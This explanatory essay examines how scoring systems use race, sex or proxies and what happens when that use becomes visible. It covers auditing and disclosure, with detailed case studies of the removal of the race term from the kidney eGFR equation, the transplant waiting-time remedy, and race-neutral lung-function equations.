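# What happens when a model's use of race, sex or their proxies becomes visible

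## What it means for a model to rely on race or sex, and who can see it

A scoring system is a formula or points table that turns facts about a person into a number that someone uses to make a decision. Banks score loan applicants. Doctors score how well a patient's kidneys work, American courts score the chance that police will arrest a defendant again, and some European welfare agencies score claims to choose which ones to investigate. Some of these systems use race, sex or nationality. These are sensitive attributes, meaning personal characteristics whose use in decisions people contest on legal or moral grounds.

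Some models use race or sex explicitly, with a line that adds or subtracts points for being Black or female. Others leave the attribute out and rely on facts that tend to go with it, such as a postcode. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have no explicit scoring rule to read, yet one may judge a man and a woman with identical records differently. When outsiders learn that a model relies on race, sex or their proxies, its owner may correct it, swap in other variables, face a lawsuit or carry on as before. The outcome depends a good deal on what the outsiders can see, and on distinctions that talk of "biased algorithms" tends to blur.

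### Direct use, proxies and unequal outcomes

Direct use means that the sensitive attribute is an input to the model. A proxy is a permitted input that correlates with the attribute and carries part of its influence. Outcomes are unequal when one group gets, for example, a loan more often than another. A hypothetical loan score can show how the three differ.

Suppose a lender has applications from 100 men and 100 women. Each applicant starts with 100 points and loses 10 for each late payment in the past two years. The weight a formula gives to an input is called its coefficient, so the coefficient of late payments here is minus 10. The lender approves anyone with at least 70 points, which allows up to three late payments. Sixty men and fifty women qualify, and another ten women have exactly four late payments. In the lender's past data, women repaid about as well as men who had one fewer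 late payment.

The lender might build that last fact into the formula by giving every woman 10 extra points. The ten women with four late payments would then reach 70, and the lender would approve sixty men and sixty women. The formula would use sex directly, and approval rates would be equal.

Or the lender might delete the sex term and give 10 points for having a loyalty card from a clothing chain whose customers are nearly all women. The card is relevant to repayment only as a sign that the applicant is a woman. If all ten women with four late payments have the card, and none of the men with four late payments do, every decision stays the same.

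Finally, the lender might drop the card too and count only late payments, still at 10 points each. The formula now contains neither sex nor a stand-in for sex, but the approval rates differ.

| Score | Sex is an input | Another input stands in for sex | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-term score | Yes | No | 60 | 60 |
| Loyalty-card score | No | Yes | 60 | 60 |
| Plain score | No | No | 60 | 50 |

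The plain score has the cleanest formula, but it refuses ten women who, according to the lender's own data, are about as safe as men it accepts. The formula is free of proxy effects only because the lender kept the late-payment penalty fixed. If a statistical program had refitted the penalty without sex, the penalty would have been slightly smaller. Women in this example have more late payments but repay better, so when sex is left out, a late payment becomes a weak sign that the applicant is a woman. The resulting change in the penalty is a proxy effect, the part of an input's weight that exists only because the input stands in for the omitted attribute. A standard statistical formula gives its size.

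Real proxies are seldom as pure as the loyalty card. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, found that earlier definitions used one name for several ideas. One is capacity, or how accurately an input can recreate the attribute. Another is use, or whether the input actually affects the decision. A postcode in a segregated city has the capacity to reveal race even if a lender never looks at the postcode. Capacity also depends on where it is measured, since a correlation may be absent across a state but strong in its largest city. Many inputs have a little capacity, so Tschantz warns that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and label almost any of them a proxy.

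Lawyers have not settled what counts as a proxy either. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) describes a lending model that does not use race but rejects applicants for having attended a particular high school, and finds no clear legal test for such variables. According to *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, courts have called geographic location and ancestry proxies for race, but have declined to do so for pending criminal charges or for hairstyles that people strongly associate with one race. In practice, this leaves much of the judgment to whoever builds the model.

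American law has two main categories of discrimination, which the U.S. Supreme Court described in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a case about firefighters' promotions. Disparate treatment is intentionally treating people differently because of a protected attribute such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule falls harder on a protected group without adequate justification. In employment, a rule is justified if it is job-related and a business necessity. European law uses the terms direct and indirect discrimination.

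The sex-term score is a clear candidate for disparate treatment. The gap in the plain score is a matter of disparate impact, which some federal rules no longer cover. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending, removed disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026. Three days later the federal health department removed it from its rules for the programs it funds, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026). The Fair Housing Act and state laws still allow disparate impact claims. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders that the bureau will still treat a neutral criterion as intentional disparate treatment if the lender adopted it as a proxy. The loyalty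 card's legal status therefore depends on why the lender chose it, which nobody can tell from the formula.

### Degrees of visibility

Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that a model's owner can reveal many separate things, to different audiences and at different times, so the common description of models as either open or secret is too simple. Five kinds of information recur in the cases.

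The shortest disclosure is a **list of inputs**. It shows whether the model uses sex directly. For the loyalty-card score, the list would read "late payments, loyalty card", and a reader would have to know who shops at the chain to suspect a proxy. The list also doesn't show how much each input affects the score. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, discuss a fuller disclosure, the model's "skeleton", which shows the inputs, the parts and their connections but not the weights. Two models with the same skeleton can behave very differently because their weights can differ.

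**Weights** also show how much each input counts. A reader would see that the card counts as much as one late payment, which is odd enough to prompt a question, but answering it takes data on who holds the card and who repaid. Owners often resist publishing weights because they say applicants will game the system. Cofone and Strandburg point out that nobody can game a characteristic that can't be changed, so this argument is weakest for race and sex themselves. It is stronger for the card, which any applicant could get.

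An outsider with the **full formula** can compute the score of any real or invented person, and so can run a paired test that compares two applications differing only in sex. This test detects the use of sex in the sex-term score but not in the loyalty-card score, which stays the same when the applicant's sex changes and the card doesn't. Source code is often less useful than a formula, because in machine learning the code shows how the program learns from data, while the rule it learned is stored in the weights. Publishing a formula also doesn't prove that the owner applied it to a given person.

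Sending test cases to the running system solves part of that last problem. Cen and Alur compare it to crash-testing a car without inspecting the components, and they consider it the minimum for a meaningful audit because the evidence comes from the system itself. Auditors can't learn the developer's intentions this way, though, and disparate treatment depends on intent.

An applicant is more likely to get an **explanation of one decision**, showing which inputs counted for or against them. A man with four late payments who was refused a loan under the loyalty-card score would learn that the payments lowered his score by 40 points and that he had no card. He could check the number of late payments, but he could not tell that a woman with the same record got the loan. The model's owner also controls what the explanation contains. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026), a study of Germany's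 public lists of government algorithms, cites work by the legal scholars Busuioc, Curtin and Almada on how such control leaves disclosure open to manipulation.

**Outcome figures by group** show how many men and women the lender approved and, where the owner can calculate it, how often the lender was wrong about each group. Cofone and Strandburg would require these figures first, because disclosing them doesn't reveal trade secrets or help people game the system. If the figures showed a large gap, the owner would have to justify it and then disclose more. The loan example shows a weakness in using approval figures this way. The sex-term score and the loyalty-card score each approve sixty men and sixty women, so the owner would have to justify only the score that doesn't use sex in any form. Error rates might help, but a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.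 Cofone and Strandburg reply that an owner who can't produce error figures for a consequential system has already failed a minimum standard.

Outsiders can measure a gap in approvals with little access to a model's internals. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small models on artificial data, then trained an auditing program to estimate the gap between two groups in each. When the auditing program was large enough, more queries cut its average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1, while access to the models' internals cut it by 0.01 to 0.03. Richer output can reduce the number of samples an audit needs. In one test in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), an auditor who saw only yes-or-no decisions needed 2,349 samples on average, while one who saw the raw values behind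 the scores needed 708, although the second audit measured a closely related quantity rather than the gap in decisions itself.

All this assumes that developers answer auditors honestly. Goyal and colleagues also simulated a developer who passes off the model's response to one person as its response to another. Auditors who saw only decisions detected this no better than chance, and detection improved as they saw more of the model's internals. These were toy models with five inputs, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to commercial systems. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, also simulated audits of a reoffending model and a health-coverage model. They found that pared-down or anonymised individual records could lead to badly wrong estimates of gaps between groups, so an organisation can claim to be open while handing over records that mislead auditors.

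### From seeing to changing

A visible sex term changes a model only if somebody reads the information, understands it, judges the use wrong, and has the power to change the model or make its owner change it. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, studied American disclosure laws on matters from food labels to factory pollution and described a similar cycle, in which users notice new information and act on it, and the disclosing organisation notices and responds. When Los Angeles County made restaurants post hygiene grades in their windows, customers moved to restaurants with better grades, hygiene improved, and hospital stays for food-related illness fell.

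The same study gives examples of failures at almost every point. Patients mostly ignored report cards on hospitals and kept asking their doctors and families. Most American shoppers did not understand the terms "carbohydrate" or "calorie" on food labels. Workers who learned of hazardous chemicals at work had little choice about where else to work, so the labels changed little. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) also reports, from its review of earlier research, that too much information makes people worse at noticing a system's errors.

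People are less likely to agree that a model's use of race or sex is wrong than that rodent droppings in a restaurant kitchen are bad. As the loan example suggests, one reader may consider a coefficient for sex discriminatory while another considers it accurate. Doctors could see the race term in a standard kidney equation for about two decades before the profession rejected it.

Oversight is the power of someone other than the owner to inspect a model's decisions and have them changed. Accountability is the owner's duty to answer for those decisions and face consequences if the answer is inadequate. A regulator might order the lender to drop the loyalty card without penalizing anyone, which is oversight with little accountability. The reverse happens when a court awards damages for last year's refusals but has no way to inspect this year's model. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of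 Canada's public register of government AI, explains that social scientists use "accountability" to mean people's ability to hold an institution responsible, while engineers often mean a system's capacity to trace and justify its own outputs. A system with excellent logs can therefore be accountable in the engineers' sense even if nobody can hold its owner responsible.

Where the chain holds, the owner may correct the model by removing the term or fixing whatever made it seem necessary. Correction can even come early. Fung and colleagues report that manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first public figures came out. A second possibility is that the owner replaces the term with a proxy. Under the pollution law, some factories may have swapped listed chemicals for unlisted and perhaps more toxic ones while their reported totals fell. Likewise, a lender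 can replace its sex term with the loyalty card and leave its decisions unchanged. A third possibility is a legal claim, which needs a plaintiff who knows enough to bring one and a law that still covers the harm. Where a link is missing, usually nothing changes.

### The cases nobody sees

The evidence on these results comes from cases that became public, and few laws require such cases to be disclosed. Only 18% of countries require governments to disclose their own algorithmic systems, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026). Independent audits are also rare, which Zaccour and colleagues attribute largely to the difficulty of getting access. Citing earlier work, they add that proof of discrimination tends to emerge only once the problem is too big to ignore. Cofone and Strandburg open with the example of Amazon's hiring software, which systematically marked down women. Amazon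 found this in its own tests, and the public learned of it from a 2018 Reuters report.

The known cases therefore lean towards large effects and towards fields that usually publish their formulas, such as medicine. They probably also lean towards cases that caused a dispute, because a lawsuit is more likely to make news than a sex term nobody objected to, so "no change" is likely to be more common than the record suggests. The cases are good evidence of what happens after exposure, but they don't show what share of such models is exposed. If reporters caught one lender using the loyalty-card score, the record would hold one case whether ten lenders used it or a thousand.

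## How the race term was removed from the kidney equation

Doctors use a short formula based on a blood test, age and sex to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work. Until 2021, the standard American versions also used race, and raised the result by 16 to 21% if the patient was Black. Medical journals and government websites published the whole formula, but kidney specialists took about two decades to remove the race term. The national transplant system then went back through old medical records to repair some of the harm.

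### What the number measures

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of blood plasma that the kidneys filter per minute, in millilitres, scaled to a standard body size. A patient whose GFR stays below 60 for three months has chronic kidney disease, and doctors use lower cut-offs to decide on drug doses and referrals. Measuring GFR directly means infusing a tracer and tracking how fast the kidneys clear it. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) describes this process as laborious, costly and invasive. Laboratories therefore usually calculate an estimate, called the eGFR.

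The estimate starts from creatinine, a waste product of muscle. Failing kidneys let creatinine build up in the blood, so a high reading suggests a low GFR. But people with more muscle make more creatinine, a high-protein diet can raise the reading, and the antibiotic trimethoprim raises it without affecting filtration. The equation includes age and sex because they help predict these differences. Even so, good equations land within 30% of the measured GFR for only 85 to 90% of people.

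In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis can begin to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their GFR falls to about 20, according to the clinical review *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. Waiting time is a major factor in who gets the next kidney from a deceased donor, and the average wait is three to five years. A patient whose eGFR reaches 20 a year later than an equally ill patient's therefore starts building up waiting time a year later.

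### Where the multiplier came from

The first widely used equation with a race term dates from 1999. It was called MDRD after the source of its data, the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease study, a trial of low-protein diets. The trial had measured GFR directly in 1,628 patients with kidney disease, about 12% of them Black. The researchers fitted the equation to 1,070 of the patients, choosing among 16 candidate factors, and tested it on the other 558. Black patients had a higher measured GFR, on average, than other patients with the same creatinine, age and sex, so the equation multiplied their estimated GFR by 1.18. The simpler version that laboratories adopted later used a multiplier of 1.212.

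The researchers' suggested explanation was that Black people have more muscle on average and so make more creatinine. Mohottige and colleagues find the support for this weak. The studies behind it relied on convenience samples and unvalidated ways of assessing muscle, and one measured children. It was also unclear who counted as Black. Study staff had assigned race themselves, probably by skin colour, and grouped Hispanic and Asian patients with white ones.

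In 2009 a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration, or CKD-EPI, published a more accurate equation from ten pooled studies with 8,254 participants. At the same creatinine, age and sex, measured GFR was 15.9% higher on average in its Black participants, so the multiplier became 1.159. The US government's kidney institute still keeps the equation online in NIDDK's *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference*. With creatinine (Scr) in milligrams per decilitre, it reads:

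eGFR = 141 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black)

Here κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. The "min" and "max" only switch between two slopes, one for low creatinine and one for high. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9, the first bracket equals 1, which leaves 141 × (Scr/0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age, times 1.159 if he is Black.

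The equation used race, a sensitive attribute, directly, but its developers included it only as a proxy for things they had not measured, such as muscle.

### One patient, two results

For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.7, dividing by 0.9 gives 4.11, and raising that to the power −1.209 gives 0.181. The age term, 0.993 to the power 50, is 0.704. Multiplying 141 by 0.181 and 0.704 gives an eGFR of 18.0. If his record lists him as Black, the race term raises the result to 20.8.

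The equation that replaced this one in 2021 has no race term. The National Kidney Foundation's *CKD-EPI Creatinine Equation (2021)* gives a man with creatinine above 0.9 a score of 142 × (Scr/0.9)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age, or 19.1 for this patient. Of the three results, only 20.8 keeps him from starting his wait. The same man with slightly lower or higher creatinine would score as follows.

| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 2009 equation, not Black | 2009 equation, Black | 2021 equation |
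|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 19.2 | 22.3 | 20.4 |
| 3.7 | 18.0 | 20.8 | 19.1 |
| 3.9 | 16.9 | 19.5 | 17.9 |

Under the 2009 equation, a Black patient's eGFR fell to 20 only when the same blood test would have given anyone else of the same age and sex 17.3. The resulting delay depended on how fast the patient's kidneys declined. A study of 1,658 Black patients, cited by Mohottige and colleagues, found that they would have reached 20 about 1.9 years sooner without the race multiplier. When an estimate is near 20, the margin of error is too large to tell from the blood test whether the patient's true GFR is above or below 20. But the multiplier raised every Black patient's estimate, so its effect did not average out across patients.

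### Two decades in plain sight

In January 2009, an archived web page from NKDEP, the federal kidney education programme, recommended the MDRD equation and included the factor "1.212 if African American". Delgado, Baweja and colleagues write in *Reassessing the Inclusion of Race in Diagnosing Kidney Diseases* that almost all American clinical laboratories reported two eGFR values with each creatinine test, one for African Americans and one for everybody else. A doctor could calculate the race multiplier by dividing the first value by the second.

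Few people objected, partly because the multiplier described a real pattern in the data and came from methods then considered state of the art. Delgado and colleagues write that researchers also saw the race adjustment as an advance at the time, because studies of measured GFR had finally included a group at high risk of kidney failure. An earlier equation, from 1976 and still used for some cancer drugs, was based on 249 men, none of whom was recorded as Black.

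The harm was also hard to see in the formula. Multiplying by 1.159 makes a patient look healthier, which hurts the patient only when combined with a transplant rule that isn't in the equation, and only if the patient's result falls within a narrow range. Working out how much it mattered required data on how quickly patients' kidneys failed. Nobody in the clinic had to do the multiplication either, because the laboratory's computer had already done it.

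Once people did start to argue, the public formula made the argument much easier. Researchers could apply it to existing health surveys without the multiplier and count who would be affected, without asking anyone's permission. One such calculation found that about a million more Black adults would receive a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease. Others could test the biological rationale. If the multiplier reflected something about Black people's bodies in general, it should have worked in Africa, but Mohottige and colleagues report that equations with the term performed poorly in South Africa and Ghana. The term also substantially overestimated kidney function among people of African ancestry in two European cohorts.

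In August 2021 the American Society of Nephrology (2021) credited medical students, residents and fellows with leading the call for change. Some specialists had also pressed for it, including Nwamaka Eneanya, who questioned the race term with two colleagues in a 2019 article in the medical journal JAMA and later joined the group that replaced the term. Delgado and colleagues connect the new scrutiny in 2020 to that year's national reckoning with racism, which spurred parts of the profession to act. Some hospitals dropped the multiplier on their own, so a Black patient's estimated kidney function could depend on where the test was done. On 2 July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology announced a joint task force. In September four members of Congress, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, asked a federal health research agency to review race-based formulas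 in medicine.

The equation was no more visible in 2020 than in 2009. Several studies calculating its effects appeared only after the task force had begun work, so they probably shaped the outcome more than they prompted the review. The first change was that more people in the profession thought the race term needed justification, and more people outside it were asking for one.

### What the task force chose

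The task force worked for ten months, starting in September 2020. At the first meeting, members declared which way they leaned. They agreed to keep the discussions confidential and heard testimony from patients, trainees and experts.

Critics of the race term argued that it delayed diagnosis, referral and transplant listing for Black patients, who have the highest rate of kidney failure. They also objected that a yes-or-no race variable ignores ancestry and doesn't fit patients of mixed background. Defenders replied that the term captured a real difference in creatinine, even if nobody fully understood it, and that giving Black patients the estimate used for everyone else might create new disparities. Delgado and colleagues conceded in the interim report that no research had conclusively traced existing disparities to the race term.

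The simplest fix was to delete the race multiplier and give everybody the "non-Black" value, as some hospitals had done. In *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) compared that option with refitting the 2009 equation to its original data, using the same method but leaving out race. They checked the equations against measured GFR in 4,050 people, 579 of them Black, from 12 other studies. The table shows the median errors.

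| Equation | Black participants | Non-Black participants | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |

These figures cover all levels of kidney function. Near an eGFR of 20 the equations differ by much less, as the worked case shows. The old equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function in this test, but deleting the multiplier produced a larger error in the other direction, so the common account that the equation simply overestimated their kidney function seems a little too simple. When Inker and colleagues adjusted for differences in how the studies had measured GFR, the old equation came out right for Black participants and too low for the rest, but the gap in error between the groups stayed the same.

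Refitting did not shrink that gap compared with simple deletion, but it split the error between the groups, so the equation underestimates one by about as much as it overestimates the other. Inker and colleagues suggest that this may be more equitable than deletion, and they note that the split depends on the share of Black people in the fitting data (about 32%). A different share would have changed the split without closing the gap.

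The refit also shows a proxy effect in a real equation. Black participants in the fitting data were older than the others on average, 53 against 44, and had higher creatinine. Without a race term, age and creatinine become weak signs that a person is Black and so has a higher GFR than the blood test suggests. As expected, the new equation lowers its estimate slightly less for higher age and creatinine. The yearly age factor went from 0.993 to 0.9938 and the creatinine exponent from −1.209 to −1.200. For the 50-year-old man who is not Black, the changes raise the result from 18.0 to 19.1, and the age term accounts for about two-thirds of the increase. This small effect applies to people of every race.

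The task force had started with 26 approaches and narrowed them to five. On 23 September 2021 the American Society of Nephrology announced the final recommendation that all American laboratories adopt the refitted equation immediately. Cynthia Delgado, one of the chairs, said the approach "balanced social justice with scientific rigor". Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) recall in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* that some saw the change as an unscientific concession to racial justice advocates.

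No regulator had ordered the change, and no one had to pay for the old equation. The societies had no single owner to confront because one group had published the equation, guideline writers had endorsed it and thousands of laboratories used it. The societies could rely on professional authority because the laboratories had no stake in keeping the multiplier.

### Giving the waiting time back

A new equation does not give back the time lost by a patient who took two extra years to reach an eGFR of 20 under the old one. Making up for that delay fell to the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the US transplant list. It banned race-based eGFR calculations for transplant purposes from 27 July 2022. Hospitals could use any equation without a race term, according to *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller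 and colleagues, 2024).

The ban applied only to new calculations, so it did not change existing places in the queue. The network therefore proposed to let hospitals apply for extra waiting time on behalf of Black candidates whom the old equation had delayed. In the first version, OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive eGFR Calculations*, participation was encouraged but optional. The board unanimously passed a compulsory version on 5 December 2022. *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*, an announcement from UNOS, which ran the network, gives 5 January 2023 as the start date and 3 January 2024 as the deadline. A later press release, Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*, dates the policy's announcement to December 2023, a year too late.

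Hospitals had to write to every kidney candidate, regardless of race, search the records of their Black candidates, apply for the waiting-time credits, write to everyone again with the result, and certify that they had finished. They must still do this for newly listed patients. According to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, the network would refer noncompliant hospitals to its standards committee. This gave the policy some accountability that the change of equation had lacked.

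A patient qualified for a credit if an old blood result gave an eGFR above 20 with the race term and 20 or below without it. Suppose the man in the worked case had his blood tested in May 2019 and began dialysis in May 2021, when his waiting time started. His 2019 laboratory report would show an eGFR of 20.8 with the race term and 18.0 without it. The hospital could submit the report, and the network would move his starting date back to May 2019, crediting him with two more years of waiting time.

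This remedy is possible only if someone can recalculate old decisions. The kidney formula was public, and many laboratory reports already included the result without the race term. Printing both numbers had done little to stop the use of race, but it later provided useful evidence. A hospital that had bought a secret score from a vendor would have had far more trouble working out what each patient was owed.

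By July 2023 more than 6,100 candidates had been credited with extra waiting time. The largest study so far, by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, appeared in JAMA Internal Medicine in March 2026. It covered 181,314 adults on the waiting list between January 2022 and June 2025, including 56,344 Black adults. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* reports that 21,119 candidates received credits totaling 51,061 years. The median credit was 1.7 years, and the middle half of credits ranged from 0.9 to 3 years.

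The researchers used an interrupted time series, which compares outcomes after a policy starts with the earlier trend to detect an immediate jump and a later change of slope. Transplants among Black candidates jumped by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 7.0. There was no significant change among other candidates, which is important because a jump on its own could come from anything else that happened in January 2023. Lyden and colleagues, using a different method and a shorter period, also found that the deceased-donor transplant rate rose for Black candidates but not for similar candidates of other races. Deaths on the waiting list fell over the period, with no apparent difference between the groups since the policy began.

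After the jump, the transplant rate for Black candidates fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month. Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, argues in HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* that the credits repaid a historical debt that is now settled, while the barriers to getting on the list remain. That may explain part of the decline, but the rate for other candidates fell by the same amount, which points to something affecting the whole list. At that pace, the initial gain would take more than four years to disappear, and the gap between the groups' trends would not necessarily close.

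A credit moves one patient up a queue and others down. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) quotes L. Ebony Boulware, who wrote a commentary on the study, as saying the results suggest the policy did not harm people of other races. The figures fit that reading, but total transplants were rising at the time, which made it easier to help one group without visibly harming another. White candidates still had the highest transplant rate.

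*A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List* (Glasgow, 2026) describes research by Jesse Schold at the University of Colorado, who found that only 32% of Black candidates' listings received a change in the year after the mandate. Some of the other candidates had lost no waiting time to the equation. Others learned of their disease only when their kidneys failed, so they had no earlier test to use as evidence.

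But some patients who had lost time couldn't prove it. Obayemi and colleagues followed the 274 patients whom the network had flagged for review at a large Chicago transplant centre. Of these, 109 received credits, with a median of 1.7 years and a mean of 2.7. Another 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records, 26 had already received a transplant, 26 had come off the list and nine had died. Old results were often scattered among emergency departments, family doctors and private laboratories. Schold also found differences between centres and suggests that patients with better access to care probably had better records. If so, the remedy worked least well for people who had received the least care. Some patients took their claims over lost time to court instead.

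### Accuracy, drug doses and cystatin C

The main scientific objection to the 2021 equation is that its errors, judged against measured GFR, differ more between Black and non-Black patients than the old equation's did. A 2024 review, *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, describes a study in which Hsu and colleagues found that removing race from creatinine equations made them less accurate and more biased, even after accounting for other influences on creatinine. This confirms that the statistical difference between the groups is real in American data, but it also casts doubt on the muscle-mass explanation that had justified the multiplier.

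The effects on people who are not Black can be large. Oliver, Nee and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Race-Free Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimations on CKD Prevalence*, applied both equations to the records of 1.5 million adults in the US military health system. The number of Black adults with moderate to severe kidney disease rose by 58%, from 4,147 to 6,556, while the number of other adults with it fell by 30%, from 27,596 to 19,213. The number of Black adults with an eGFR below 20 rose from 144 to 191, and the number of others fell from 719 to 515. In the worked table, the eGFR of the man with a creatinine of 3.5 who is not Black rises from 19.2 under the old equation to 20.4 under the new one, so he has to wait longer to join the transplant queue.

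Defenders of the change answer that the new errors are mostly within the 30% margin that doctors already accept, and that at least 85% of estimates for both groups were inside that margin under every equation. This is a fair reply for a doctor following one patient over time, but it is weaker where a fixed cut-off applies to thousands of people, as the critics themselves argued about the multiplier. The stronger reply rests on a judgment about harms that accuracy figures alone cannot settle. Black Americans are over three times as likely as white Americans to suffer kidney failure, so a delayed diagnosis harms them more on average than an early one.

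Drug dosing raises a similar difficulty, because many drugs have a minimum eGFR and a lower estimate can lead a doctor to cut the dose or withhold the drug. Opponents of removal worried that Black patients would receive too little chemotherapy, lose access to the diabetes drug metformin or miss out on clinical trials. Other patients face the opposite risk, since a higher estimate may expose them to a drug that their kidneys can't handle. The old equation was not a safe guide for cancer treatment either. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer*, a 2026 review, notes that the data behind these equations typically left out people with cancer.

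According to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney testing in people with diabetes, the European laboratory federation still supports the 2009 equation but does not report a separate value for Black patients. This keeps the estimates accurate for most Europeans. In the American data, this option underestimated Black people's kidney function the most, but the overestimates in the two European cohorts suggest that the right correction may be smaller in Europe.

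Much of the disagreement would matter less if laboratories measured cystatin C, a protein that the kidneys also clear from the blood and that muscle and diet affect less than creatinine. When researchers built an equation from cystatin C alone in 2012, adding a race term did not improve it. When they combined cystatin C with creatinine, the race multiplier was 1.08, down from 1.159 in the equation that used creatinine alone. Inker and colleagues later refitted the combined equation without race and found that more than 90% of its estimates were within 30% of the measured value for both Black and non-Black patients. The gap between the two groups was also smaller than under the new creatinine equation.

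For this reason, the task force recommended wider use of cystatin C, especially to confirm a doubtful creatinine result. *Improving Equity in Chronic Kidney Disease Care*, from the laboratory medicine association ADLM, gives the same advice. In 2021 few laboratories ran the test routinely, and Inker and colleagues called for faster and cheaper methods. For the man with a creatinine of 3.7, a cystatin C test would be a better guide to whether he is above or below 20 than any of the three numbers in the table.

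## What replaced race in other medical formulas

In June 2020, before the kidney task force had met, Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones published *Hidden in Plain Sight* in the New England Journal of Medicine. The article described thirteen clinical tools that adjust for race, including the kidney equation and others in fields from heart surgery to bone health.

The doctors could report the size of most of the race terms without inside access, because developers had described the tools in journals and often offered them as free online calculators. One heart-failure score is three points higher for any patient who is not Black, which makes Black patients appear to be at lower risk and may direct care away from them. Anyone with a web browser could run a paired test on one surgical calculator by changing only the patient's race. It puts a low-risk patient's chance of dying during a coronary bypass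 at 0.492% if the patient is white and 0.586% if the patient is Black, which might discourage an operation.

The developers published the numbers in their formulas but did not always explain them. The American Heart Association gave no rationale for adding three points to the scores of patients who are not Black. A score for kidney stones also adds three points, out of a possible 13, for these patients, but race did not predict stones when other researchers tested the score on new patients.

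Developers have since revised several of the tools, including three on the list that cover lung tests, childbirth and urinary infections in small children. A fourth case, the dementia tests used by a football compensation fund, was not on the list and became public through a lawsuit that August.

### Lung tests

A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out and how fast. The doctor compares the reading with a reference value, the result expected from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. American machines lowered the reference value by 10 to 15% for Black patients and 4 to 6% for Asian patients.

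Suppose the expected value for a white man of a certain age and height is 5 litres. A 15% correction lowers it to 4.25 litres for a Black man of the same age and height. If he blows out 3.75 litres, his result is 88% of the expected value and looks healthy. Without the correction it would be 75%, which suggests disease. The reference equations were public, but the machine's software selected which one to apply, so a doctor who saw only the percentage could easily miss the adjustment.

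In 2023 the American Thoracic Society, the main professional body for lung doctors, advised laboratories to stop choosing lung function equations by race and to use a single equation called GLI Global. No new variable replaced race. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* explains that GLI Global is a weighted average of the older race-specific equations, so it is "race neutral" only in the sense that laboratories apply the same equation to everyone. Expected lung function rose for Black patients and fell for white patients, by amounts that depend on the weights in the average.

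*Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (Diao, He and colleagues, 2024) compared the old and new equations using the C statistic, the probability that a model ranks a person who later falls ill above one who doesn't. Across outcomes such as new disease and death, their C statistics differed by at most 0.011, so neither set was clearly the better predictor. But switching could change whether 12.5 million Americans count as having impaired breathing. It would also change who may work as a firefighter and how much veterans receive for damaged lungs. The table shows the projected changes for the two groups with the largest shifts, as Managed Healthcare Executive (2024) reported them. "Impaired" here means reduced lung function without blocked airways.

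| Group | Classed as impaired | Ineligible for firefighting | Veterans' disability pay per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.34 million more | 754,000 more | $1.1 billion more |
| White | 5.3 million fewer | 1.27 million fewer | $524 million less |

The same change therefore helps a Black veteran claiming disability pay and hurts a Black applicant to a fire department, even though no one's lungs have changed. It has the opposite effects on white veterans and applicants.

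Hospital records show shifts in the directions that Diao and colleagues projected. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* (2026) covers a hospital that treats many poor patients. The interpretation of one standard measure, the amount of air a person blows out in the first second, changed from normal to abnormal in 14.7% of Black patients' tests and from abnormal to normal in none. Among white patients, it changed from abnormal to normal in 10% of tests.

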